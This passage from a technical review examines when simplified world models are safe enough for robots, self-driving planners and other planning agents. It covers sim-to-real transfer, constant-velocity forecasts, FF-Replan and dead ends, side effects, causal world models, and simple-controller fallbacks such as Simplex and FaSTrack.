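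They recorded how the real robot responded to commands and fitted a model with eight parameters, which describe how promptly it speeds up, slows down and turns. They put this model into Habitat and compared three ways of training an agent:

| Motion in the training simulator | Success in simulation with the fitted motion model | Success in a real office |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of 25 cm and turns of 10° | 58% | 15% |
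| Commanded speeds reached instantly | 1% | 20% |
| Fitted motion model | 97% | 40% |

The real tests are weaker evidence than the simulated ones because there were only 20 of them, and luck could explain the gap between eight successes and three or four. The simulated tests covered 2,500 routes, but they used the same motion model that one of the three agents had trained with, which gave that agent an advantage. Each agent succeeded at least 92% of the time in its own training simulator, so those scores didn't help in choosing between them.

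Leaving out momentum did little harm in the Spot study but a great deal in Bono and colleagues' study, and the robots' turning speeds help explain the difference. Spot could turn at no more than 0.3 radians a second and made a decision every second, so it turned by at most 17° between decisions. Bono and colleagues' robot could turn ten times as fast and made three decisions a second, so it could turn by 57° between decisions. A robot turning that quickly ends up facing the wrong way if it takes a moment to stop.

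A model with eight parameters is still very simple. The researchers chose it over a full physics simulation because it took less computation and didn't require an exact copy of the robot's control program. Their result supports including detail that affects the robot's decisions, as with the reduced models of the nuclear plant, but not detailed physics in general.

Their measure of success also ignored collisions, which matters for one of their comparisons. They ran a conventional planner with a map of the office they had made beforehand with a laser scanner. It reached the goal in 80% of the real runs, compared with 55% for a learned agent with extra training in a scan of the same building. After they rearranged the furniture, the figures were 90% and 60%. But the conventional planner hit things far more often, so it was less safe despite its higher success rate. The laser scans at a single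 height, so thin obstacles and those mostly above or below the beam can be missing from the map.

Another approach removes the shift by training the robot in a copy of the place where it will work. Chhablani, Ye and colleagues, in *EmbodiedSplat*, filmed university rooms with a phone for 20 to 30 minutes each, turned the recordings into 3D models, and trained an agent further inside them. The agent had to find the spot where a given photograph was taken. In the real rooms, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of an agent trained only on scans of real homes, and 40 points higher than that of one trained only on artificial homes.

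This shows that a detailed model of the right place is useful. It doesn't show how well the agent copes when the place changes, because the agent trained on a copy of the test site. It also doesn't compare a detailed copy of the rooms with a crude one. An agent with further training in a rough model of the same rooms might have gained much of the same benefit.

### Simple forecasts in ordinary traffic

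In self-driving research, a planner built from simple rules beat planners trained on human driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, uses a very coarse model of other road users, predicting that every car and pedestrian will keep its present speed and direction for the next eight seconds.

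PDM-Closed follows the middle of its lane. At each moment it simulates 15 plans, which combine five target speeds with three positions (the middle of the lane, or a metre to either side). It scores each plan for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best plan leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

Over 1,118 short scenarios in which the other cars reacted to the planner, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100. The best learned planner scored 72, and the others scored between 50 and 55. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula published in 2000 for following the car ahead at a safe distance, scored 77, higher than any learned planner. The learned planners were better at predicting what the human driver had done, which most of them were trained to do, but they drove worse. This is another case of objective mismatch. One planner that ignored all other traffic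 had the best prediction score, 86, but scored only 54 for driving.

It is less clear how much the coarse forecasts contributed. When Dauner and colleagues removed them, the score fell from 92 to 86, so coarse forecasts were better than none. But they didn't test more detailed forecasts in the same planner, which is the comparison that matters here. The learned planners also differed from PDM-Closed in almost every other respect. Most of them imitate human driving directly and don't search a world model.

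PDM-Closed also had an unusual advantage because it simulates its own car with the same steering controller and vehicle model as the benchmark, and its scoring closely resembles the benchmark's. So the planner combined a coarse model of other road users with a nearly perfect model of its own car and of the benchmark's scoring. It also received an exact map and the exact positions of everything around it, which a real car doesn't have.

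### Simple forecasts in unusual traffic

Dauner's team pointed out that they hadn't tested new towns or new kinds of situation. A year later, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) tested rare situations in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* They created 80 scenarios by altering ones from nuPlan. They added roadworks, crashed cars, badly parked vehicles or pedestrians who step into the road, or gave the car a destination that required it to change lanes. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary scenarios.

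| Planner | Type | Ordinary traffic | Rare situations | Reached the required lane | Avoided collisions when a lane change was required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 0% | 100% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with a rule for changing lanes | Rules | 75 | 31 | 52% | 80% |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 33% | 93% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 30% | 87% |
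| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 40% | 43% |

PDM-Closed still had the highest score, but it lost 50 points, more than any other planner except GameFormer. PDM-Open, the learned planner that ignores other traffic, lost only 29. The rule-based planner stayed ahead because it had started so far ahead, and the change in conditions hurt it at least as much as most of its rivals. (The comparison is rough, since the new benchmark also scores completed lane changes and gives zero to a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle.)

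The two planners that never collided also never reached the required lane, because neither can change lanes. They avoided collisions because they had few possible actions, so their record is weak evidence of how well they forecast. When the researchers gave the Intelligent Driver Model a rule for changing lanes, it reached the required lane about half the time, but its collision-free rate fell to 80%. Some of the collisions happened because the planner wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake.

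Something similar happened when a small language model chose the manoeuvre and PDM-Closed worked out the path. The overall score rose to 53, then a record on this benchmark, and the car reached the required lane 43% of the time. But its collision-free rate fell from 100% to 87%. A planner that stays in its lane is safe in these tests partly because the scenario ends before staying there causes trouble.

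Pedestrians are a harder test of constant-velocity forecasts. Dauner's team supports its planner by citing studies of such forecasts for both pedestrians and cars. But these forecasts assume that someone waiting at a bus stop will stay there, because their current speed is zero. In ten of the rare scenarios, a pedestrian starts to cross just as the car approaches, often from a place like a bus stop where a careful driver would expect it.

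PDM-Closed scored 48 in these scenarios, while the simpler Intelligent Driver Model scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute this mainly to PDM-Closed's short horizon, since it compared possible speeds over only the next two seconds. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped. A short horizon limits the harm from bad forecasts, but here it left too little time to brake.

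At accident sites, seven of the eight planners in the main comparison scored zero, and DTPP scored 18. To get past a crash, a planner must predict that the stopped cars won't move again, then leave its lane. A constant-velocity forecast correctly predicts that a stationary car will stay where it is, but PDM-Closed still stopped behind the wreck because none of its 15 plans took it into another lane.

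These scores are for planners from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show which kind of planner leads in 2026. They do show that a planner could score almost perfectly in ordinary traffic and still earn less than half the possible points on a benchmark of rare situations.

### Learned world models with altered images

Learned world models can fail after changes that have nothing to do with how objects move. *stable-worldmodel* includes a test of three such models on the task of pushing a block to a target. Each model encodes camera images as lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. LeWM and PLDM learned their image encoders from recordings of the task, while DINO-WM uses a general-purpose image network that other researchers had trained beforehand. The table shows how often planning succeeded:

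| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background colour cut the success of two models by almost nine-tenths, even though it doesn't affect how the block slides. A coarser model that tracked only the positions of the pusher and the block would have been unaffected, as long as another program could still find them in the image. But it would do no better than those two models with a block of a different shape, because shape does change how the block moves.

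DINO-WM's success rate fell only two points when the pusher changed colour, perhaps because its image network was trained on a much wider range of colours. But its success rate was already low, so it could not have fallen far. Success rates before any change were also much lower here than in the platform's standard test, where LeWM scored 94%, PLDM 78% and DINO-WM 92%. The table is therefore good evidence that these models are fragile, but it doesn't reliably show which is the most robust.

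The experiment didn't vary model complexity in a controlled way, and it measured success rather than damage. As described earlier, a model's prediction error was also a poor predictor of whether its plan would fail. One possible reason comes from the standard test, where TD-MPC2, another learned model, succeeded only 12% of the time when it learned from fixed recordings, while an agent that imitated the recorded actions succeeded 75% of the time. The researchers suspect that TD-MPC2's planner chose actions unlike those in the recordings, which misled the model. If so, the planner itself caused a distribution shift, in addition to any change in the environment.

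### Updating the model after the change

Instead of choosing a model that can withstand a change, engineers can let the model learn from it. The method from *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, which also makes the goal look easier to reach, refits part of the model to the five most recent observations each time the agent replans. It helped even when nothing had changed, so its average gain after a change doesn't measure robustness alone. The table separates the two effects, using images that the researchers distorted by, for example, blurring or darkening them:

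| Model and task | Normal images, fixed model | Distorted images, fixed model | Normal images, updated model | Distorted images, updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, pushing a block | 80% | 59% | 92% | 69% |
| LeWM, reaching with an arm | 98% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| LeWM, moving between rooms | 94% | 61% | 91% | 57% |
| Temporal straightening, pushing a block | 68% | 48% | 92% | 74% |
| DINO-WM, pushing a block | 77% | 45% | 81% | 59% |

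For LeWM on the block-pushing task, distortion cost the fixed model about 22 points and the updated model about 24. Updating made the agent better in general without making it less sensitive to the change. On the reaching task, by contrast, the loss shrank from 46 points to 29. When the agent had to move between rooms, updating made it slightly worse with or without distortion, and the paper leaves the reason open. (The researchers set the strength of the distortion separately for each model and task, so the rows don't show which model resists distortion best.)

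Changes in physics hurt performance less in these experiments than changes in appearance. In a maze task with altered mass or damping, planning with the fixed model still succeeded 86% of the time, and updating the model raised this only to 89%. Frequent replanning may explain the difference, since it lets an agent correct its course when it drifts, as long as it can still tell from the image where it is.

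The most awkward result for safety is that optimism helped and pessimism hurt. The researchers tried reversing the adjustment on two tasks with distorted images, so that the goal looked harder to reach:

| Adjustment to the model | Pushing a block | Reaching with an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal looks easier to reach | 76% | 75% |
| None (fit to observations only) | 45% | 71% |
| Goal looks harder to reach | 33% | 61% |

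An optimistic agent tries a promising action and updates its model if the action fails. That works well when a failed attempt only wastes time. Here the agent was scored on whether it reached the goal within 30 replans, with no penalty for anything that happened on the way. Beside a staircase, the same adjustment could favour a model that predicts the robot can move safely along the edge, and the agent would correct that model only after the robot fell. The optimistic agent's results don't conflict with the case for pessimism in the previous section, because they come from tasks where a mistake does no lasting harm.

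### What else could explain the results

A simple model often gives an agent more practice for the same amount of computation, but this advantage is separate from robustness. If computing speed was the main reason for Spot's success, a faster physics simulation would remove most of Spot's performance gap. Truong's team replies that there will always be a harder task that uses up the available computing power. To separate the effects of speed and simplicity, researchers would have to train policies for the same number of steps in both simulations and test them on the real robot.

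Frequent feedback also hides a model's errors. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After two seconds, a constant-velocity forecast puts it 6 metres too far ahead, which is more than a car's length. But PDM-Closed makes a new forecast every tenth of a second, when the error is only 1.5 cm. Its forecasts can be poor as long as the car it drives still has room to react. The pedestrian scenarios were difficult because the car sometimes didn't have that room.

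In some tests, a capable lower layer handled what the simple model left out. Spot's controller kept the robot on its feet, and its collision avoidance protected it within 10 cm of obstacles. The simulation could omit balance only because Boston Dynamics' engineers had already built it into the controller. Truong and colleagues accept that a robot can't learn to walk, or to handle objects with its fingers, in a simulation without physics. A fair account of their system's simplicity would have to include the controller, whose workings nobody outside the company can inspect.

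Finally, a test may not contain the change that would expose a model's weakness. Hallgarten's team searched the ordinary nuPlan test scenarios for hard cases and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of these, the simulation was at fault, for example because a car started off the road or other drivers ran a red light. In another 13, the planner made a basic error, such as getting stuck at a stop line. None of the 51 required the car to negotiate a lane change with other traffic, which is how PDM-Closed could score 92 without being able to change lanes.

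## When does leaving out detail make an agent dangerous?

An agent can't plan around a hazard that its world model leaves out. If the delivery robot's model has no state for the bottom of the stairs, the edge route and the wall route differ only in length, and the planner picks the shorter one however long it searches. Allowing for model error doesn't help either if every model in the uncertainty set or ensemble leaves out the same hazard.

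Leaving out detail also tends to make a model too optimistic. Engineers often simplify by dropping unlikely outcomes, and because most actions usually work, the dropped outcomes are mostly failures. The control models that left out fast lags were too optimistic as well, since they predicted that any gain would be safe.

However, an agent that replans can often correct for what its model left out. A 2004 planning competition was an early test of how much replanning can correct.

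### Winning by ignoring chance

FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning when actions have uncertain results. Most entrants used the probabilities of those results to plan, but FF-Replan ignored them. It assumed that every action would have its most likely result and passed the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. It followed FF's plan until something unexpected happened, then planned again from there (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*).

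Fourteen of the 20 problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, with some chance of dropping a block or driving to the wrong city. Each planner had 30 attempts at each problem. FF-Replan succeeded every time on 12 of the 14 and never on the other two, apparently because FF took too long. Dropping a block causes only a short delay, because the planner can pick it up again.

Yoon and colleagues later tested a second version, which turns each possible result of an action into a separate action that the planner can choose. The table shows successes out of 30 on five of the remaining problems:

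| Problem | Can the agent get stuck for good? | Most likely result only (the 2004 winner) | Every result as a choice | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with a risk of flat tyres, help available | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving with a risk of flat tyres, no help | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Moving discs between pegs, with risky shortcuts | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
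| Air travel in which each step needs many tries | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The first two rows come close to a controlled experiment. Both problems offer one road with spare tyres along it and one without. If a driver has a flat tyre and no spare, they can call for help at a penalty in the first problem, while in the second the trip ends. The first version of FF-Replan has no flat tyres in its model, so it has no reason to take the road with the spares. The second version includes flat tyres but plans as though it could choose not to have one.

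The last row shows a different weakness. Each step of the journey usually fails, so a model that keeps only the most likely result predicts that the traveller will never arrive. The first version therefore found no plan.

The second version of FF-Replan wasn't an official entry in the next competition, in 2006, but in Yoon and colleagues' tests it reached the goal in 77% of attempts, compared with 54% for the official winner. It even had the best record in three of the five kinds of problem with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues give two reasons: FF-Replan could handle larger problems than planners that calculated with probabilities, and many of the problems required little care. In one set of driving problems, it seems to have been lucky not to get flat tyres. They write that competition problems mostly didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

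### Dead ends

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems defeat planners like FF-Replan. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), summarises their conditions. The agent must have more than one way to reach the goal, and its choice must affect what happens. One choice must also make a dead end more likely than another does, although either could still lead to the goal.

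In the simplest example, someone is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. People nearby will certainly put it back if asked. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% risk of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely result of each action predicts that the climb will succeed, so it chooses to climb down without the ladder.

The risk doesn't have to be that large. Suppose the delivery robot can reach an office in three moves beside the stairs or in five moves down another corridor. Someone has just waxed the floor by the stairs, so each move there carries a 5% chance of a fall. The robot completes the short route 0.95³, or 86%, of the time, and the long route every time. A planner that ignores chance picks the short route because it takes fewer moves. Replanning after each move doesn't help, because the short route looks clear until the robot falls, and then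 it can't continue.

Suppose the stairs have a railing, so that a slip only wastes a move. The short route then takes 3/0.95, or about 3.2, moves on average, and the planner that ignores chance makes the right choice. That remains true unless recovering from a slip takes more than about 12 extra moves. The model has the same 5% error in both cases, which differ only in whether the robot can recover from a slip. Wang and colleagues call this recoverability, meaning the agent still has a workable route back to an acceptable state and enough time to take it.

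Little and Thiebaux also considered a planner that looks for the single most probable path to the goal. It gives each outcome a penalty of −log(p), where p is the outcome's probability, and minimises the total. This planner would ask for the ladder and send the robot down the long corridor. But it goes wrong when a good choice can succeed in several ways. Suppose one lift reaches the office 60% of the time and otherwise jams for good. A second lift always works but stops at random at one of three doors, all of which lead to the office. Each path through the second lift has a probability of only 33%, so the planner takes the first lift.

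A model that leaves out chance can still be safe if its simplifications are cautious. If engineers mark every square beside the stairs as a wall, the robot takes the long corridor without calculating any probabilities. But it also takes the long corridor on days when the floor is dry and it could use the short route.

### Putting some of the detail back

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, treat FF-Replan as the extreme case in a family of reduced models. A designer sorts each action's results into primary results, which the model always includes, and exceptions. The planner prepares for at most k exceptions in one trip, using a counter in each state that starts at k and falls by one with every exception. When the counter reaches zero, the model leaves out any further exceptions. The first version of FF-Replan has one primary result for each action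 and k = 0.

On the waxed floor, k = 1 is enough. A fall ends the trip, so a planner that allows for one exception calculates the 14% risk exactly. But k = 1 misses accidents that require two failures. If the robot has two independent brakes and each fails once in 100 stops, both fail about once in 10,000 stops. A planner with k = 1 prepares for the first failure and assumes that the second can't follow. (Pineda and Zilberstein's definitions also assume that the goal stays reachable from every state, so a designer would have to represent a fall as something like a very expensive rescue.)

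Another approach is to add detail only near danger. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement that slides into the street 10% of the time when it moves fast and 2% of the time when it moves slowly. If the robot's model leaves out sliding, a robot that slides into the street will have no plan for being there and will have to stop there to make one. The time this takes is a hazard even when the robot can recover.

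A person lists the features that make a state a bad place to stop and replan. The program then explores small samples of the problem at random to estimate how likely each state is to lead to one of those places. Where the probability is at least 25%, the planner uses the full model, and elsewhere it assumes the most likely result. The planner needs the full model in the states that lead to the danger, because switching to it once the robot is in the road is too late.

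Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared this mixed model with two uniform ones on 16 simulated problems. The figures below are averages of their results for the number of times the agent reached a risky state without a plan:

| Task | One result per action | Two results per action | Full model near risky states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging an electric car | 16.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Driving round a racetrack | 23.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
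| Sailing in changing wind | 38.0 | 20.4 | 4.1 |

Depending on the task, the mixed model's plans cost on average 4% to 8% more than the best possible plans, compared with 33% to 68% more for the model with one result per action. Planning with the mixed model was also faster than with the full model on every problem. Adding detail everywhere was less reliable. On two of the sailing problems, planning with two results per action led to risky states more often than planning with one.

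These are counts of awkward moments, not accidents. In the sailing task, moving away from the goal is treated as one sign of risk. The method also needs a full model that contains the hazard and a person who can describe what counts as dangerous.

### Harm that doesn't interrupt the task

A robot that slides into the road ends up somewhere its plan didn't predict, but an agent can also cause harm while everything in its model goes as predicted. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that obeys traffic rules and yields to pedestrians but drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. Its model includes the road and the travel time but not the splash, so nothing prompts the car to replan. In a real case from 2016, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal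 faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, spreading the mess around the house.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, including whether they are reversible, whether the agent can observe them, and whether they prevent the agent from finishing its task. Designers find side effects that don't prevent this especially hard to foresee. Observing a side effect may not be enough for the agent to recognize it as a problem. A robot may detect a scratch it made on a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches.

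One remedy is to learn a penalty from people's complaints and let the agent give up to a fixed amount of performance to avoid it. For example, a car with a 10% allowance could take a route up to 10% slower to avoid puddles. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that this method is unsuitable when safety is at stake, because the task still takes priority. The agent also can't learn from complaints until someone has been harmed, which may be acceptable for a splash from a puddle but not for a fall down a staircase.

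Missing knowledge can also make an agent too timid. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and wouldn't move. The software lacked the information that edging forward scares the birds away, and engineers later added it.

### Enough for the task, too little for safety

Engineers can leave a lot of detail out of a world model without hurting an agent's performance, as they did with MuZero. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may contain enough information for the task but not enough for safety. Two situations can lead to the same reward but require different actions to avoid harm. If a model merges them, the agent can't choose the safe action in each.

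To make this precise, let h be everything the agent has observed, z the model's summary of it, r the future reward and c the future harm. The summary is enough for the task if, for every action a,

E[r | z, a] = E[r | h, a]

For safety, it is enough that the same equation holds with c in place of r. The equation for r doesn't imply the one for c unless the reward already counts the harm.

Suppose the robot's reward depends only on when the parcel arrives. On one trip in 50, the camera shows someone standing near a corner, and a robot that takes the corner fast hits that person one time in 20. A collision barely delays the parcel, so a model trained to predict the reward may merge these trips with the others. It then assigns every fast corner the average collision risk, 1 in 1,000. If the engineers allow any risk below 1 in 500, the robot will take the corner fast even when its camera shows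 a person there and the actual risk is 1 in 20.

The evidence for this mechanism in real systems is still indirect. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which learned visual models used their limited capacity on predictable but irrelevant background, which lowered the agents' rewards. Those studies measured lost reward rather than harm, and they don't identify which parts of a model's summary represent physical hazards. Wang and colleagues also point out that a feature shown to be irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety. Anyone using the methods in earlier sections that keep only the information needed for a decision therefore has to include safety in the definition of that decision.

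### Fishing two species at once

A fishery can collapse because of a species that nobody is trying to catch. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compared two standard fishing rules with a policy learned by trial and error in a simulator. Under constant escapement, fishers catch everything above a fixed stock size and stop fishing below it. This is the best rule in many single-species models. Under constant mortality, they catch the same share of the stock every year.

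The experiments used four simulated fisheries, each managed for up to 200 years. The score was the total catch. If any species fell below 0.05, on a scale where unfished stocks lie between 0.5 and 1, the run ended and the score included a penalty.

| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species | The learned policy rediscovered constant escapement; constant mortality did considerably worse |
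| Three species, one of them fished | All did about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The learned policy did best and constant escapement worst |
| The same, with one fished species breeding more slowly over time | The learned policy did best and constant escapement worst |

In the three-species fisheries, a predator eats the other two species, which compete with each other. Nobody fishes the predator, yet most of the collapses were near-extinctions of the predator. The equations suggest why. If X and Y are the stocks of the two prey species, the predator's numbers change each year by a fraction

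0.1 (X + 1.1Y) − 0.1

The textbook rule for a single species keeps its stock at half the natural maximum of 1. The rule looks safe for each prey species on its own, but applying it to both at once endangers the predator. If boats fish only X, and Y stays at 0.8, the predator grows by 3.8% a year. If boats hold both species at 0.5, the predator grows by only 0.5% a year, and one bad season for its prey can send it into decline.

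The learned policy resembles constant escapement, except that the stock size at which fishing stops depends on the other species. When the predator becomes scarce, boats catch less of its prey. Managers using constant mortality could also prevent most collapses by fishing less, but they would lose much of the catch.

The study doesn't directly compare a simple world model with a detailed one. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tuned both standard rules on the full three-species simulator, so the rules did worse because they couldn't respond to the predator. The learned policy also had exact counts of all three species, and the researchers tested it in the simulator it had trained in. They retrained it whenever they varied the simulator's parameters, so they didn't test how it copes with a fishery it wasn't trained for.

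The result still makes it hard to judge how harmful an omission is from the size of the effect left out. The links between species were mostly weak compared with the species' own growth, and ignoring them did no noticeable harm when boats fished one species. In Boettiger's herring example, leaving out a feeding link even led to the better plan.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which limits what it can leave out. A causal model records which things influence which others, so an agent can use it to predict what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. On the office floor, shine and poor grip go together because wax causes both. An agent whose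 model only links shine to poor grip will wrongly predict less grip when someone installs brighter lamps and the floor looks shinier.

The theorem starts from a limit on regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best policy. For every shift σ in a large set,

E[U | best policy for σ] − E[U | agent's policy for σ] ≤ δ

U is the reward. If δ is zero, the agent's choices under all these shifts are enough to work out the exact causal model of everything that influences the reward. If δ is small, they give only an approximate model, with errors in its probabilities roughly proportional to δ.

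A robot's choices can reveal its world model. Suppose the edge route is worth 1 when the floor grips and 0 when it is slippery, while the wall route is always worth 0.9. The edge route is better if the chance of a slippery floor is below 10%. An experimenter waxes the floor on a random fraction of days and tells the robot the fraction. If the robot switches to the wall when the fraction reaches 5%, it must be acting as though the floor is slippery on about 5.3% of the other days, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. The experimenter can then change something else, such as the humidity, and repeat the test to find out whether the robot acts as though humidity affects grip.

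The assumptions are demanding. The set of shifts must include changes to every variable that influences the reward, and random mixtures of those changes. The agent must be told which shift has happened. No single policy can be best under all the shifts, since an agent that followed it would need to know nothing else. The proof also excludes rare coincidences, such as two influences that cancel exactly. Finally, the agent makes one decision, which may affect the reward only directly and not by changing other variables. Most planning breaks this last condition, but a 2025 paper by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to decisions that work through other variables. (Richens and others have since proved a related result about agents that can pursue many different goals.)

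A coarse causal model can satisfy the theorem. It needs only the variables that influence the reward, so it can leave out the posters on the wall. It needs the link between wax and grip but not the physics of friction. It can treat wax and spilt water as one cause of poor grip if both require the same action. But the theorem rules out a coarse model that includes the shine but omits the wax, even if it predicts very well in the original building.

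The accepted loss, δ, also matters. If δ is 0.01, the robot may switch routes when the total chance of a slippery floor is anywhere between 9% and 11%, so its choices reveal the chance on ordinary days to within about one percentage point. If δ is 0.1, the robot can always take the wall route, because doing so loses at most 0.1, which happens when the floor never slips. It then needs no model of the floor. An agent can therefore cope with many shifts while knowing very little if it has a safe and fairly good fallback and doesn't have to get nearly the best result every time.

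The theorem also covers only what influences the agent's reward. If the robot's reward leaves out harm to bystanders, the robot could meet the regret limit under every shift without learning anything about what hurts them.

Real agents usually have to work out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes how an agent could track both its situation and the shift that might have occurred. Suppose the delivery robot starts 10% sure that someone has waxed the floor. If it skews on 2% of moves on a normal floor and 20% on a waxed one, a single skew raises that belief to 53%, and the planner can then favour the wall. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, even with this added uncertainty, planning keeps the mathematical form that standard algorithms rely on.

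They report no experiments, and they note that two different shifts can produce the same observations. The agent also chooses from a set of possible shifts in the variables its model already has, so if the designer left out grip, the robot can't consider that grip has changed.

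## How can an agent combine a simple model with a detailed one?

Engineers can sometimes use both a simple model and a detailed one. In some designs, a complex controller operates the agent, and a simple, verified controller takes over near danger. In others, a simple model makes the plans, and a detailed model determines how large a safety margin they need.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two programs for sorting a list. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but provably correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, it uses the slow program. As long as the fast program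 can only rearrange the items, the final list is always correct.

Commands to a robot are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the robot safe after the command. States from which it can are called recoverable.

Suppose the delivery robot can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, and its simple controller only brakes. At 1 metre per second it needs 0.2 m to stop. If it is moving towards the top step at that speed and is 0.15 m away, it is already in a dead end, because braking can no longer stop it before the edge.

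Every twentieth of a second, the complex controller proposes a command, and a monitor predicts where the robot would be a twentieth of a second later. If that state is recoverable, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise it brakes. The robot needs 0.20 m to stop. At 0.26 m from the top step, driving on would leave 0.21 m, so the monitor allows it. At 0.24 m, it would leave 0.19 m, so the robot brakes at once and stops 4 cm short of the edge.

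Engineers have to prove that the simple controller keeps the system safe starting from any recoverable state, and that the monitor rejects every command that would lead out of those states. They don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which could be a neural network or a person. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part not corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller run on time and work correctly despite those faults. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating system crash can break the guarantee by stopping the monitor or the simple controller.

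The F-16 fighter has a similar system for avoiding the ground, with the pilot as the complex controller. The system keeps predicting the path of one fixed manoeuvre: rolling the wings level and pulling up. When that path would meet the terrain, with a buffer added, the system takes over. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

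The proof applies to the model, so it may not hold for the real system. If wax halves the robot's grip, the robot needs 0.4 m to stop and will go over the edge if it starts braking 0.24 m away.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on a robot designed for jobs such as parcel delivery. The robot had to stay within a metre of its path. Their model tracks only the robot's sideways offset and heading, and assumes the wheels do exactly what the controller commands. They divided the possible states into small boxes and kept those from which the simple controller would provably bring the robot back without breaking the one-metre limit.

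They then made the main controller steer the wrong way. In 4,000 simulated runs that matched the model, checking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The table shows the largest deviations on circular paths when the model was no longer exact:

| How far ahead the monitor checked | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
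| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Checking further ahead makes the monitor switch sooner, which leaves a margin for effects the model omits. Only the 0.75-second check kept the real robot within a metre in every test. The model was equally simple in every row, so the improvement came from allowing for its errors. But the researchers chose the margin by trial, and there is no proof that it would be enough on a different surface.

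The system was still usable with the margin. With a 0.6-second check, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban test track three times. Apart from the start and finish, the simple controller took over about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot strayed no more than 0.41 m.

### Plan simply and widen the obstacles

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the simple model for planning instead. Its planner treats a drone as a point that can change direction instantly, which makes planning fast. A real drone has to tilt before it can change course, so it can't follow such a plan exactly. *FaSTrack* uses a detailed model with ten variables, including tilt and speed, to work out how far the drone could stray from the plan.

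Before the flight, a computer treats the problem as a chase and calculates

V(r) = max over the point's moves and the wind, min over the drone's controls, of the largest distance between them

Here r is the drone's starting position and motion relative to the point. The calculation assumes that the point moves to get away from the drone, the wind widens the gap, and the drone follows as closely as it can. The tracking error bound is the lowest value of V over all starting conditions. The planner doesn't choose the point's path to get away from the drone, so the drone usually stays closer than this bound.

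For a robot on a straight line, the bound is v²/a, where v is the planned point's top speed and a is the robot's maximum acceleration or braking. Suppose v is 1 metre per second and a is 2.5 metres per second squared. If the point suddenly reverses at top speed, the robot needs 0.8 seconds to match its new velocity, and their relative position shifts by 0.8 m in that time. The robot does best if it was trailing by 0.4 m, because it then ends up only 0.4 m away on the other side, so the bound is 0.4 m.

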